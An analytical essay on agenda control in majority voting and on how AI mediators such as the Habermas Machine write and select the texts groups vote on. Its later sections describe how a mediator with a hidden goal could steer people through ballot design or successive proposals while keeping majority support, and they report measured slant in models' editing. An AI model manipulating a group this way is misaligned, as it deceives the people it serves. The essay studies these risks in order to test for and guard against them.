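This example shows that a group can't judge its safety by its members' average foresight, but one small example doesn't establish that mixed groups are usually safer.

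Most people probably vote myopically in informal groups. Feld and Grofman (1996), in *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"*, argue that looking ahead is often impossible because it requires a known agenda and detailed knowledge of everyone else's preferences. The calculations are hard even when the agenda is fixed. A vote is also a public statement, and someone who votes inconsistently may lose credibility. Voter 3, for example, would have to explain two votes against their own favourite plan.

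These arguments are theoretical, but Eckel and Holt (1989) found something similar in laboratory committees. Members rarely voted strategically when a committee first met, but did so more often after facing the same decision several times. A group that meets a mediator once, to settle one dispute, doesn't get that practice.

### Refusing to vote for small gains

The four votes that left all three neighbours worse off would fail if people voted yes only for a gain of more than 1.5 homes (counting one percentage point as one home). But a setter who knew this threshold could choose slightly different proposals.

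| Plan | Votes for | Supporters' gains, in homes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 homes, 60% (the default) | | |
| 135 homes, 75% | B and C | 1.7 and 1.7 |
| 135 homes, 8% | A and B | 2.1 and 2.4 |
| 189 homes, 62% | B and C | 4.2 and 1.7 |
| 13 homes, 62% | A and C | 1.9 and 1.8 |

A threshold this small hardly protects the three neighbours. The group ends up with 13 homes instead of four, and all three neighbours still like the outcome much less than the default.

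A larger required gain protects them completely. The default is 28.3 homes from A's ideal point and 44.7 from B's, or 73 in total. Their ideal points are 60 apart, so no plan can bring that total below 60. A and B can therefore gain at most 13 between them, so they can't both gain more than 6.5. The same is true of A and C, while B and C can't both gain more than 2.3. If all three insist on gaining more than 6.5 homes, no plan can win a majority against the default.

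Far less resistance would stop the cycle among the five neighbours. After Cara raised her preferred share to 70%, a majority could replace Ann's plan only with both Bill's and Cara's votes, because Ann couldn't gain from any change and Dan and Eve couldn't both gain from the same one. Ann's plan was so close to the straight line between Bill's and Cara's ideal points that the two of them couldn't both gain more than about 0.3 of a home. The cycle that began there depended on people voting to reopen an agreement for a gain of less than a third of a home, and it would be surprising if many people did.

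### A threshold that protects any group

Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, proved that no proposal can displace the plan at the yolk's centre if each voter accepts only a gain larger than the yolk's radius, *r*. This holds for any number of voters and issues.

Suppose the plan at the yolk's centre is the default and a mediator proposes a rival outside the yolk. The straight line from the centre to the rival crosses the yolk's edge at a point *r* from the centre. At least half of the voters are on the tangent at that point or on the centre's side of it, because otherwise the median line parallel to the tangent would miss the yolk. For these voters, the rival is at least as far away as the crossing point, which can't be more than *r* closer to them than the centre is. None of them can gain more than *r*, so the rival's supporters are all beyond the tangent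 and are not a majority. If the rival is inside the yolk, nobody can gain more than *r*, because the rival is at most *r* from the centre.

The guarantee sets a higher threshold than these three neighbours need. Their yolk has a radius of 17.6 homes, but no proposal can beat the plan at its centre if they ignore gains of up to about 5.4 homes. A lower threshold of 4.6 homes is enough to make a different plan unbeatable, with roughly 116 homes and 56% of them below market rent.

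A threshold also slows movement away from the centre. Without one, each vote can take the group up to 2*r* further from the centre. A threshold of *t* cuts this to 2*r* − *t*, by the reasoning in Tovey's proof. If the five neighbours insisted on gaining more than two homes, a setter would need at least 16 votes, instead of nine, to take them from Ann's plan to one 40 units from the centre.

If *t* exceeds 2*r*, every proposal that passes moves the group at least *t* − 2*r* closer to the centre, so voting cannot cycle and must eventually end. With a threshold of six homes, the five neighbours would need at most 25 votes to get from a plan 40 units out to one that no other plan could beat. Tovey considers the assumption that voters are myopic a significant weakness of the result.

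In random groups, the threshold needed for some plan to be stable also seems to be well below the yolk's radius. *Stability in Spatial Voting Games with Restricted Preference Maximizing* (Bräuninger, 2007) treats the threshold as the cost of making a decision and estimates the smallest threshold at which some plan is stable. Its simulated groups had between three and 101 voters scattered over a square.

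In that work, Bräuninger wrongly claimed that the stable plans at the lowest threshold include the "finagle point", the position from which a candidate needs the least room to shift to beat any rival. Tovey (2010), in *The Finagle Point and the Epsilon-Core*, found a gap in the proof, and Martin and Nganmeni (2019), in *The finagle point might not be within the Ɛ-core*, gave a counterexample with seven voters. Tovey concluded that the results about thresholds and the yolk still hold if the finagle point is left out.

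A threshold may leave several very different plans stable. Tovey (2010) gives an example in *A finite exact algorithm for epsilon-core membership in two dimensions* where the stable plans form separate clusters on the map. A setter could then choose which cluster the group ends up in, even if it couldn't move the group afterwards.

### Where a threshold does little

Reluctance to vote for small gains protects voters much less against a bad default than against a long series of proposals. When the neighbours were deciding only the below-market share, a setter facing a default of 20% could get 80%. If Ann insisted on a gain of more than five percentage points, the setter could still get almost 75%. A threshold like Ann's restricts the setter at every vote, so its effect adds up over a long series but is small for a single proposal.

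It is also cheap to overcome when a group is dividing money. In the earlier example, A had £40,000 of a £100,000 fund, B had £30,000, C had £20,000 and the setter had £10,000. Suppose A, B and C are myopic and each wants at least £1,000 for a yes vote. The setter first takes everything from A and pays B and C £1,000 each. It then takes B's £31,000, paying A and C £1,000 each, and finally takes C's £22,000, paying A and B the same. After three rounds the setter has £97,000. The setter can easily pay two people £1,000 each out of a third person's whole share, but in the building dispute it has nothing to offer except the plan itself.

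The same reluctance can leave a group with a poor plan when a modest improvement is available. If the three neighbours accepted a new plan only for a gain of 6.5 homes, they would turn down many changes that two of them wanted.

### Ignoring similar plans and skipped compromises

People may also ignore a proposal because it is too similar to the current plan, however much they would gain from it. Feld and Grofman call this "no-quibbling". They show that if every proposal must differ from the current plan by at least *m*, and *m* is larger than 2*r*, no proposal can beat a plan within *m*/2 − *r* of the yolk's centre. For the five neighbours, a minimum change of ten homes or percentage points would protect every plan within about 2.8 units of the centre, including Ann's.

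But a minimum change does little to help a group that is already further out, and a setter leading people outward wants large jumps anyway. Tovey places three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle and constructs majority cycles arbitrarily far from them, with arbitrarily large steps.

Feld and Grofman describe another habit that would restrict a setter far more. People might reject any proposal that skips a compromise, meaning a plan on the straight line between the proposal and the default that would beat both. The square of the group's distance from the centre could then rise by at most *r*² per vote. A setter would need at least 42 votes, instead of four, to take the three neighbours as far out as the four-home plan, and more than 300 to take the five neighbours 40 units out.

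Feld and Grofman think this "no-skipping" rule is the least intuitive of the norms they consider, and they have no evidence that people follow it. Still, it resembles the common suggestion to meet in the middle. When the mediator asked the three neighbours to replace 197 homes with four, someone could have suggested voting on 100. The mediator would have had to refuse, which might have made its aims obvious.

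### A flying club and its agenda

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Early discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had an opportunity to shape the agenda. They designed one to produce the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose a fleet of that kind.

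The club met only once, so nobody can know what it would have chosen under a different agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) followed up with laboratory committees, where they could shape members' preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes. They concluded that within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda seems to be enough by itself to determine the decision. They did not know how wide that range was.

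Their agendas split the options into groups. A first vote might decide between all the large fleets and all the small ones, and later votes would split the remaining options. Plott and Levine assumed that some people vote for the group that contains their favourite option, others vote against the group that contains their least favourite, and others vote for the group whose options they like more on average. None of these rules requires predicting how others will vote. A setter who knows roughly how common each rule is can choose the splits accordingly.

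This is good evidence that an agenda can steer people who don't look far ahead. It is less direct evidence about McKelvey's paths, because the agenda was fixed and each vote permanently eliminated options, whereas a mediator that revises a draft can bring an option back.

*Forward and Backward Agenda Procedures* (Rick Wilson, 1986) compares two ways of ordering votes. Under the forward procedure, a committee votes on each proposal as it arises, and the winner becomes the new default. Under the backward procedure, the committee collects the proposals first and votes on the original default last. The two procedures led to different outcomes. Repeated mediation resembles the forward procedure, which lacks the protection of a final vote between the surviving proposal and the original default.

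Control over the order of votes doesn't always matter. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, had laboratory committees decide a series of unrelated proposals and gave each member one bonus vote to use on any of them. In theory, a chair could use the order to signal where their own bonus vote would go, and gain slightly. Participants had trouble working this out. Most used the bonus vote on the issue they cared about most, and they earned almost exactly what they would have earned if the chair had not controlled the order. In McKelvey's and Ali and colleagues' models, the setter has power because passing one proposal changes the alternatives to the next, which didn't happen in this experiment because the proposals were unrelated.

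### Setters who hold back

A setter with the power to exploit a group may not use all of that power. In 1978, Isaac and Plott studied a procedure in which one committee member made proposals and the others could only ratify or reject them. The outcomes came close to the theoretical prediction, but the predicted outcome also seemed fair to some people. The experiment therefore could not show whether the outcomes were due to the setter's power or a shared sense of fairness.

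In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control: Imposition or Bargaining?* (1984), Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller found that agenda setters influenced the result but tended to bargain with voters and settle for less than Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts. A setter may hold back out of fairness, or because it expects voters to reject an offer that looks greedy. Only the second reason would restrain an AI mediator that had an aim but no sense of fairness, and it depends on voters noticing that the offer is greedy.

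Voters' sense of fairness can help a chair. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 225 people, in committees of three, voted on three separate proposals without being able to talk to each other. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two from each of the others, so everyone would gain two points if all three passed. Selfish people who reasoned backwards from the last vote would still reject all three, because a majority loses from each and nobody has a reason to return a favour after getting what they want.

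In some committees a computer ordered the proposals at random, and in others one member, the chair, chose the order. Many people voted for early proposals that left them worse off, apparently hoping that the beneficiary would support theirs later. Chairs could therefore profit by putting their own proposal early, and most behaved selfishly when choosing the order. They profited more when votes were public. Members whose proposals came late sometimes retaliated, mainly when votes were secret, but not often enough to deter the chairs. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members did, which made supporting them more worthwhile.

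An outside mediator has no vote to return a favour with, so it couldn't profit in quite this way. But the experiment gives reason not to read votes as plain statements of preference. If Dan votes for a plan because Ann backed his last suggestion, a mediator that assumes he prefers the plan will revise it in the wrong direction.

The experiment also bears on whether voters can cooperate against an agenda setter. Members of Fischbacher and Schudy's committees cooperated a good deal without promises or conversation. Neighbours who talk and will meet again might cooperate more.

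### Committees without a setter

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) studied five-person committees in which anyone could make proposals. The experimenters assigned each member a point on a map with two axes and paid members according to how close the final decision came to their points. In some committees one plan, called the core, could beat all others, and the core predicted the decision better than any rival theory did. In others no such plan existed, but the decisions were still much less scattered than McKelvey's chaos theorem had led people to expect. Committees playing for small payments gave considerably different results from those playing for large ones.

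*Experiments on the core* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1981) later qualified both findings. When members could discuss freely, how well the core predicted outcomes also depended on which other alternatives were available and how majorities ranked them. A core that predicts well in one set of committees may therefore predict badly where the alternatives differ.

Salant and Goodstein (1990), in *Predicting Committee Behavior in Majority Rule Voting Experiments*, suspected that earlier committees had missed the core because of flaws in the experiments. They designed a voting procedure in which strategic members should always reach the core, but their committees often chose something else. They then proposed that people ignore gains below a threshold. Their theory predicts a "selection set" of likely decisions instead of a single point, and they report that it fits their own results and those of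 past experiments.

They devised the theory to explain their own data, so its fit to those data is weak support. Its fit to earlier experiments is more persuasive. A threshold would explain why committees often stop near the core without reaching it, since the last few steps offer too little to be worth a vote. It would also explain why an empty core makes so little difference, because in groups like the five neighbours, even a very small threshold restores a stable plan.

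William Bianco and colleagues tested the uncovered set in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008), using computer-linked committees of five and paper-based groups of 35. The decisions were overwhelmingly in or near the set, and when the experimenters shifted the set by changing members' preferences, the decisions moved with it. Majorities could still overturn these decisions, so they were central but not stable. This agrees with the geometry, in which moving inward is easy but moving outward takes planning, which nobody can carry out without a single agenda setter.

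Most of these committees made only one decision. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) took two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott and had committees make repeated decisions with the same preferences each time. The results moved away from the core over time, even though the core should have remained just as attractive. Members may have learned to trade favours or share the gains more evenly. Either way, evidence from a single decision may overstate how close to the core a group stays when it keeps voting. However, these committees made a series of separate decisions and did not vote on successive drafts of one proposal.

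The rule for when voting stops could also matter, although Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stopping rules for majority voting* that some theories make the same prediction whatever the rule. A committee that stops when its members are satisfied is in a different position from one whose mediator can call another vote whenever the result doesn't suit it.

All of this evidence comes from small groups with little at stake. Fischbacher and Schudy's participants earned about €12.50 on average for 75 minutes. People who will live beside the site for twenty years might think harder about each vote, or feel so strongly about one issue that they ignore the rest. Experimenters also told participants exactly what each outcome was worth to them. Someone who isn't sure whether they prefer 48 homes to 50 will probably need a larger improvement before they vote for a change.

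### Testing a setter that adapts

None of these experiments tests the main prediction of Ali and colleagues, because none combines all three of its conditions: a setter with a favourite outcome chooses each proposal after the previous vote, every plan that passes becomes the new default, and voters are told which round is final. Ali and colleagues' four-plan example would be easy to run with three paid voters and a fourth participant as the setter.

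Proposals Y, X and W, made in that order, would pass whether or not people looked ahead, so the result would not show how they had reasoned. Proposing W in the first round would distinguish myopic groups, which would reject it unanimously, from far-sighted groups, which would pass it.

An experimenter could then repeat the game with the same people to see whether experience helps the setter or the voters. It would be helping the setter if voters rejected W at first and later accepted it, and helping the voters if they learned to reject every proposal until the last round or to keep a promise to each other.

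## How existing AI mediators write, select and revise proposals

A setter writes every proposal, has a favourite outcome and can keep calling votes until the group reaches it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the best-studied AI mediator, also writes every text that its users vote on. But it chooses among its drafts by predicting what the group will like, rather than pursuing a favourite outcome, and in the published trials it revised each text only once. It does have one advantage over a setter, because its users had no way to reject all of its texts.

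### From opinions to a final choice

Tessler and colleagues ran the trials in 2023 with groups of about five UK adults, who considered questions such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. Participants dealt only with the system and never with each other. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
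2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners to show.
5. The participants rank the statements they see, and the same counting method picks a winner.
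6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that winner.
7. The system writes revised statements in the same way, now also using the critiques and the first winner, and the participants rank them.
8. Each participant chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), participants rank the top four statements.

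The Schulze method counts votes by comparing the statements in pairs. A statement that beats each of the others wins. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method compares the chains of victories that link the statements, judging each chain by its weakest victory. Very similar statements don't split the vote, so a mediator can't weaken a popular position by putting several versions of it on the ballot.

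Steps 5 and 7 have no default, because neither ballot includes "no statement" and the revised statements compete only with each other. Participants also rated how strongly they agreed with each text, so a group could show that it disliked them all, but one would still win. Step 8 is the only vote in which a new text has to beat an old one, which makes the first winner the default. McKelvey's sequences consist of many such votes.

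A mediator with an aim of its own could exploit the lack of a default. The setter who wanted 50 homes with none below market rent needed five votes to bring neighbours A, B and C to that plan, because each proposal had to beat the plan before it. If the neighbours could only rank four texts, and the setter wrote all four within a home or two of its favourite plan, one of those texts would win immediately. The limits from the yolk wouldn't constrain the setter, because they apply to how far a majority will move from a default.

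The Habermas Machine's statements are not binding, so its users could ignore a text like that. In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues describe its outputs as proposals that people can approve or reject. But a group that used the same ballots to make a binding decision would need to add a "none of these" option.

They also describe a version that runs for more rounds, up to a preset stopping point. If every round ended with a choice between the old winner and the new one, those choices would form a sequence much like McKelvey's.

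### What the trials found

In 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues made one randomly chosen member the mediator and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this comparison included no critiques or revisions. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length.

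In three further sets of trials, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put work into it. To check, the researchers gave revised statements to 245 other people. This group ranked statements that took account of their critiques above those that ignored them.

Groups also moved closer together. If 80% of a group agrees with a position and 20% disagrees, the group's agreement score is 60. The average score rose by between six and nine points, and in one set of trials the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. In 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, the score did not change. Groups may converge just as much with a human mediator, since an exploratory analysis found a similar shift in the rounds where the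 human's statement beat the AI's.

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a program that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning, and measured where each text lay on a line from "disagree" to "agree". People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the winning first statement leaned towards the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

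A setter revises towards whichever majority will take it closer to its goal. The Habermas Machine revised towards the people who objected, which is what most people would want from a mediator. Revising this way also gives participants a reason to exaggerate their objections. The system assumes that people are sincere, and Tessler and colleagues say in their reassessment that some might learn with practice to manipulate it.

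On the same line from "disagree" to "agree", 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. This is the closest the trials come to showing whether a mediator's text can go outside its users' opinions. The result is reassuring but limited, because the range covers only one direction out of 768. A statement about lowering the voting age could fall between yes and no and still include a condition that nobody had asked for. Majority cycles also need a second issue, which the analysis did not measure.

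These results come from an early system built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. A mediator built on a current model might not produce the same percentages.

### Building a majority two coalitions at a time

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a mediator that does have a default. Each person starts as a coalition of one, with an ideal document. The mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise, which is an average of their documents that gives more weight to the larger coalition's. Members who prefer the compromise to the original default can join a new coalition around it. The process ends when one coalition has a majority.

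Because the default never changes, this mediator can't lead a group outward step by step. If people vote for the text closer to their own views, everyone in the winning coalition prefers the chosen document to the original default, so the mediator can't take the group any further than a single proposal could.

The mediator can still affect which majority forms. Suppose the default for A, B and C is the terrible plan from the earlier sequence, with four homes and 60% below market rent. The mediator picks one neighbour at random and then the neighbour closest to them. B and C are both closer to A than to each other, so the first pair always includes A. If the mediator pairs A with B, it proposes 130 homes with 40%, both accept, and the process ends. If it pairs A with C, the group gets 100 homes with 70%. The random draw therefore decides which plan the group gets, and a mediator that favoured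 one plan could choose the pair itself instead.

With the much better default of 120 homes and 60%, A would refuse both plans because each is slightly further from A's ideal point than the default is. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the worse default gives the mediator more plans to choose from.

Briman and colleagues tested the mediator on simulated people whose ideal documents were sentences about global warming. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote those sentences and the compromises. The table shows the average number of proposals made before a majority formed.

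| How the mediator wrote its proposal | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|
| Wrote ten sentences and chose the one closest to the average (three versions of the instructions) | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| Wrote one sentence | 7.5 |
| Wrote a random sentence | 41.8 |

The simulated voters judged sentences by the same kind of distance that the mediator was minimising, so aiming for the average unsurprisingly worked. The simulations are more informative about the choice of coalitions. When the mediator favoured coalitions far from the centre, the final text was on average further from what its supporters wanted. Briman and colleagues found the same effect in another set of simulations, on a map with two axes.

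This mediator doesn't plan ahead. Briman and colleagues list two extensions for future work. Mediators could plan a whole sequence of mergers, and voters could compare each proposal with their coalition's current document instead of the original default. Together, these changes would make the mediator much more like McKelvey's setter.

### Systems in which others write the options

Some designs have no central control over the text. In *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent represents each participant and can add its own candidate statement when it judges that an important position is missing, so no central model decides the options. All the agents rank the statements, and the Schulze method picks the current winner. Participants therefore depend on their agents to rank the statements as they would.

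*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform where people do the writing. Each participant proposes a question to put to a panel of speakers, and the group ranks the questions. Participants then give feedback on each question, and its author can improve it. Near the end, they rank the questions again to choose which ones to submit. The system runs the timetable and explains each stage.

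The table compares these systems with the setter.

| | Who writes the options | Who selects | If people reject a text | Rounds | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter in the formal models | The setter | A majority, between each proposal and the default | The default stands | As many as the rules allow | The setter's own preference |
| Habermas Machine | The system, from people's opinions and critiques | Predicted rankings narrow the drafts, then people rank them | People can keep the first winner at the end, but can't refuse every text | One revision | Predicted support across the group |
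| Briman and colleagues' mediator | The mediator | The members of two coalitions | They stay in their coalition and the original default stands | Until one coalition has a majority | Closeness to the average of two coalitions' texts |
| *Habermolt* | People's AI agents | All the agents, by ranking | Another text in the pool wins | Open-ended | Support in the agents' rankings |
| Question-writing platform | The participants | The participants, by ranking | The group doesn't submit that question | One ranking before discussion and two after | Nothing of its own |

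The Habermas Machine and the coalition mediator both control the text, as the setter does. The important difference is in their objectives, shown in the last column. If a mediator is designed only to maximize approval, there may be little reason to worry about how it could use that control.

### Why seeking approval favours the centre

In a direct vote, a text at the centre of the yolk beats any text more than 2*r* away. So if a mediator writes widely scattered drafts and one of them is near the centre, the distant ones will tend to lose to it. A mediator that picks the draft with the most predicted support will usually pick a fairly central one, and it has no reason to lead the group through a long series of distant proposals.

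Tessler and colleagues removed parts of their AI mediator to see which mattered, and report that the simulated election did most to produce statements that people agreed with. The system's popularity therefore seems to come from how it selects statements as well as from fluent writing.

The smaller the yolk, the closer approval keeps a text to the centre. The five neighbours' yolk is small, but the yolk for A, B and C is large enough to allow very different plans.

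### Several texts can be almost equally popular

The table below shows how far each of five plans is from the ideal points of A, B and C, counting one percentage point as one home.

| Plan | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 homes, 53% | 18 | 49 | 49 | 38.6 |
| 100 homes, 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40.0 |
| 130 homes, 50% | 32 | 32 | 58 | 40.5 |
| 110 homes, 70% | 32 | 58 | 32 | 40.5 |
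| 130 homes, 70% | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42.4 |

The averages differ by less than four homes, but C's distance ranges from 32 to 60. A mediator that maximised average approval would choose the first plan if it could measure approval exactly. If its predictions were off by a couple of homes per person, it could just as easily choose the second, third or fourth. Its users would not object to the total, but B and C might object strongly to who got what.

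The result also depends on how the mediator combines people's preferences. One that considered only the least satisfied person would choose the fifth plan, 24 homes away from the first. Tessler and colleagues recount that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine could use a similar rule, with options ranging from equal weight for everyone to counting only the person who disagreed most. They call the choice of rule a "transparent lever" for controlling how much different views count. The rule is transparent if someone publishes it, but most participants would struggle to predict how changing it would affect the result.

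The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of averages, but a mediator that uses rankings can still choose which proposals people rank. For example, it could choose three plans to show the neighbours, who then rank them honestly.

| Plans on the ballot | Winner |
|---|---|
| 113 homes, 53%; 100 homes, 40%; 130 homes, 50% | 113 homes, 53% |
| 113 homes, 53%; 100 homes, 40%; 130 homes, 70% | 130 homes, 70% |
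| 100 homes, 40%; 130 homes, 70%; 130 homes, 50% | 130 homes, 50% |
| 100 homes, 40%; 130 homes, 70%; 110 homes, 70% | 110 homes, 70% |

Each winner beats both of its rivals by two votes to one. A mediator that preferred any of these four plans could get it with a single ballot, and could truthfully report that a majority preferred it to every alternative on the ballot. The mediator wouldn't need a bad default, a long sequence of proposals or dishonest voting.

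This makes the contents of the ballot at least as important as the counting rule. The 2024 system's only requirement for variety was that the model couldn't propose exactly the same statement twice. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the candidates should reflect the spread of opinion in the group. Letting people add their own texts, as *Habermolt* does through their agents, would also help, but there might still be no outright winner. If someone added 113 homes with 53% to the third ballot, the top three plans would form a cycle of two-to-one victories, which would require a tie-break.

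Approval may also favour vague texts. All three neighbours could probably agree to "a good number of homes, with a substantial share at affordable rents". Whoever later turned that into numbers would make the decision that the group thought it had made. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising agreement in large groups might lead to short, bland and uninformative statements. The statements in their trials were informative, but the groups had no more than five members.

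Their proposed solution for large groups would give the mediator another choice to make. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters' statements. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage. But if a bare majority decided at each level, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the result, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Whoever assigned people to tables could then influence the result without writing any of the statements. A system that looked for broad agreement at each table would be less vulnerable to this.

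### Leaning without an aim

When two texts are about equally popular, even a slight tendency in the model that writes them could decide which one the group gets. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for such tendencies in nine language models. They asked the models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. Models from all five families they tested shifted posts in consistent directions, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism.

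The models' stated opinions only roughly predicted these shifts (a correlation of 0.41). When asked directly, the models were positive about atheism, yet their edits made posts about it more negative. Someone checking a mediator for bias would therefore have to compare the texts it receives with the texts it writes, rather than only ask for its views.

An operator can also make a model lean to one side with a single instruction. The social network X has a feature that uses the Grok model to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it for 78 posts about abortion and had another model classify the 1,170 sentences that Grok wrote. In explanations of pro-choice posts, 35% of the sentences supported the post, compared with more than half in explanations of pro-life posts. They traced the difference to a guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, they found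 no statistically significant bias.

In simulations of a social network, the average opinion eventually shifted up to 8.9 times as far as the AI's edits alone would have moved it, because people kept responding to each other's edited posts. The formal version of the model treats each edit as moving an opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards a point that the AI treats as neutral. If a mediator's revisions did the same to a draft, each covering 5% of the remaining distance, and nobody corrected them, ten revisions would move the text about 40% of the way to that point.

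Votes and critiques would correct some of this, since people would object once the text became clearly worse for them. Votes and critiques would be much less likely to stop a drift between plans that most people liked about equally. The social media evidence also involved no voting or group statements, so it shows that AI editing can slant text but doesn't show how much a mediator would slant its proposals.

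Tessler and colleagues looked for effects of bias in their own system. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in which every group considered the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, the share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. This could mean that discussion leads people to similar conclusions, or that the system nudged every group the same way.

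To tell these apart, the researchers checked whether people moved further towards a position when more of the system's statements favoured it. They found no statistically significant relationship. The estimate was positive but imprecise, so a modest effect remains possible. The test also measured only movement for or against each position, so it would have missed a lean on a side issue.

In the trials, 155 outside raters judged the AI's statements less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that seeing the AI as neutral could make participants less critical of what it writes. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the worry is reasonable because participants' critiques are the main check on the system's text. Sætra also objects to agreement as the goal, because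 people may settle on wording without understanding why they disagreed.

### Giving the same system an aim

Turning the Habermas Machine into a setter would require few new components. It already writes many drafts and predicts what each person will think of them. It could discard the drafts predicted to lose to the current text, then keep whichever remaining draft was closest to a chosen goal instead of the most popular one. In a group of five, a draft would need three predicted yes votes. The operator would also have to allow more rounds and make each new text compete with the last. Participants would see the same screens, and each statement would still have majority support when it passed.

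Neither Tessler and colleagues' trials nor Briman and colleagues' simulations tested whether a mediator with an aim could steer a group through successive votes. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied AI systems that edit or explain posts, not ones that put proposals to a vote. The argument that an AI mediator could act as a setter is therefore based on the formal theory and on the similarity between AI mediation and the procedure in that theory.

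A direct test could use two versions of the same mediator, one that picks drafts for their predicted popularity and one that also has a hidden goal. Researchers would randomly assign groups to each version, run perhaps six rounds, and tell participants about the hidden goal afterwards. They should compare how far the texts moved towards the goal, and ask participants at the end whether they preferred the final text to the one they started with. Majority support in each round couldn't show this, because McKelvey's setter also wins a majority in every round.

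## What an AI mediator can know about voters and how many rounds it can run

In McKelvey's model and in Ali and colleagues' model, the agenda setter knows exactly what every voter wants and has as many rounds as it needs. No AI mediator has that knowledge. The best recent predictions of a person's survey answers are correct about three-quarters of the time. But a mediator that can try again after a failed vote doesn't need perfect knowledge, and it could run thousands of rounds if people let AI agents vote for them.

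### Predicting what one person wants

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then asked a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version) to answer 150 questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes as each person would.

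| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph by the person about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, compared two weeks later | 79.5% |

The short paragraph barely helped, but it described the person in general. Users of the Habermas Machine write about the question they are discussing, which should help more. The interviews could have been much shorter, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

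The last row suggests that if people agree with their own earlier answers only four times in five, a mediator can't count on them to notice when one plan is better than another by half a home.

Training on the task helps. A smaller model that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. Tessler and colleagues likewise report that their small, dated model, trained on people's rankings, predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose one. They doubt that any model will ever predict preferences perfectly.

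Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with what the person did in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.629, these "digital twins" scored 0.748. Predictions from demographic details alone scored 0.746, and predictions with no personal information scored 0.734. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only 0.20.

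The two results may differ because Park and colleagues' information matched their questions more closely. Their interviews stated or implied the answers to about half of the questions, while Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new subjects. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that models predict views tied to a political party better than they predict personal judgments. Neighbours arguing about 48 or 50 homes are making a personal judgment, so a mediator would have to ask them.

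Choices about money may be even harder to predict. In Park and colleagues' games about sharing and trust, played for real money, even predictions based on the richest information were no better than guessing the average choice. The simulated people also acted more like earnings-maximisers than the real people did. A setter needs the fewest rounds when dividing money, but a mediator relying on such predictions could easily underestimate how many people would reject an unfair offer.

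### Why a group average is not enough

Predicting a group's answers is easier than predicting each member's. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found that models predicted the distribution of a group's answers more accurately when asked for it directly than when used to simulate the members one by one. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Adding a trained model's predictions to a random sample of them gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The trained models also tended to predict individual choices better than assuming that everyone follows their side's candidate.

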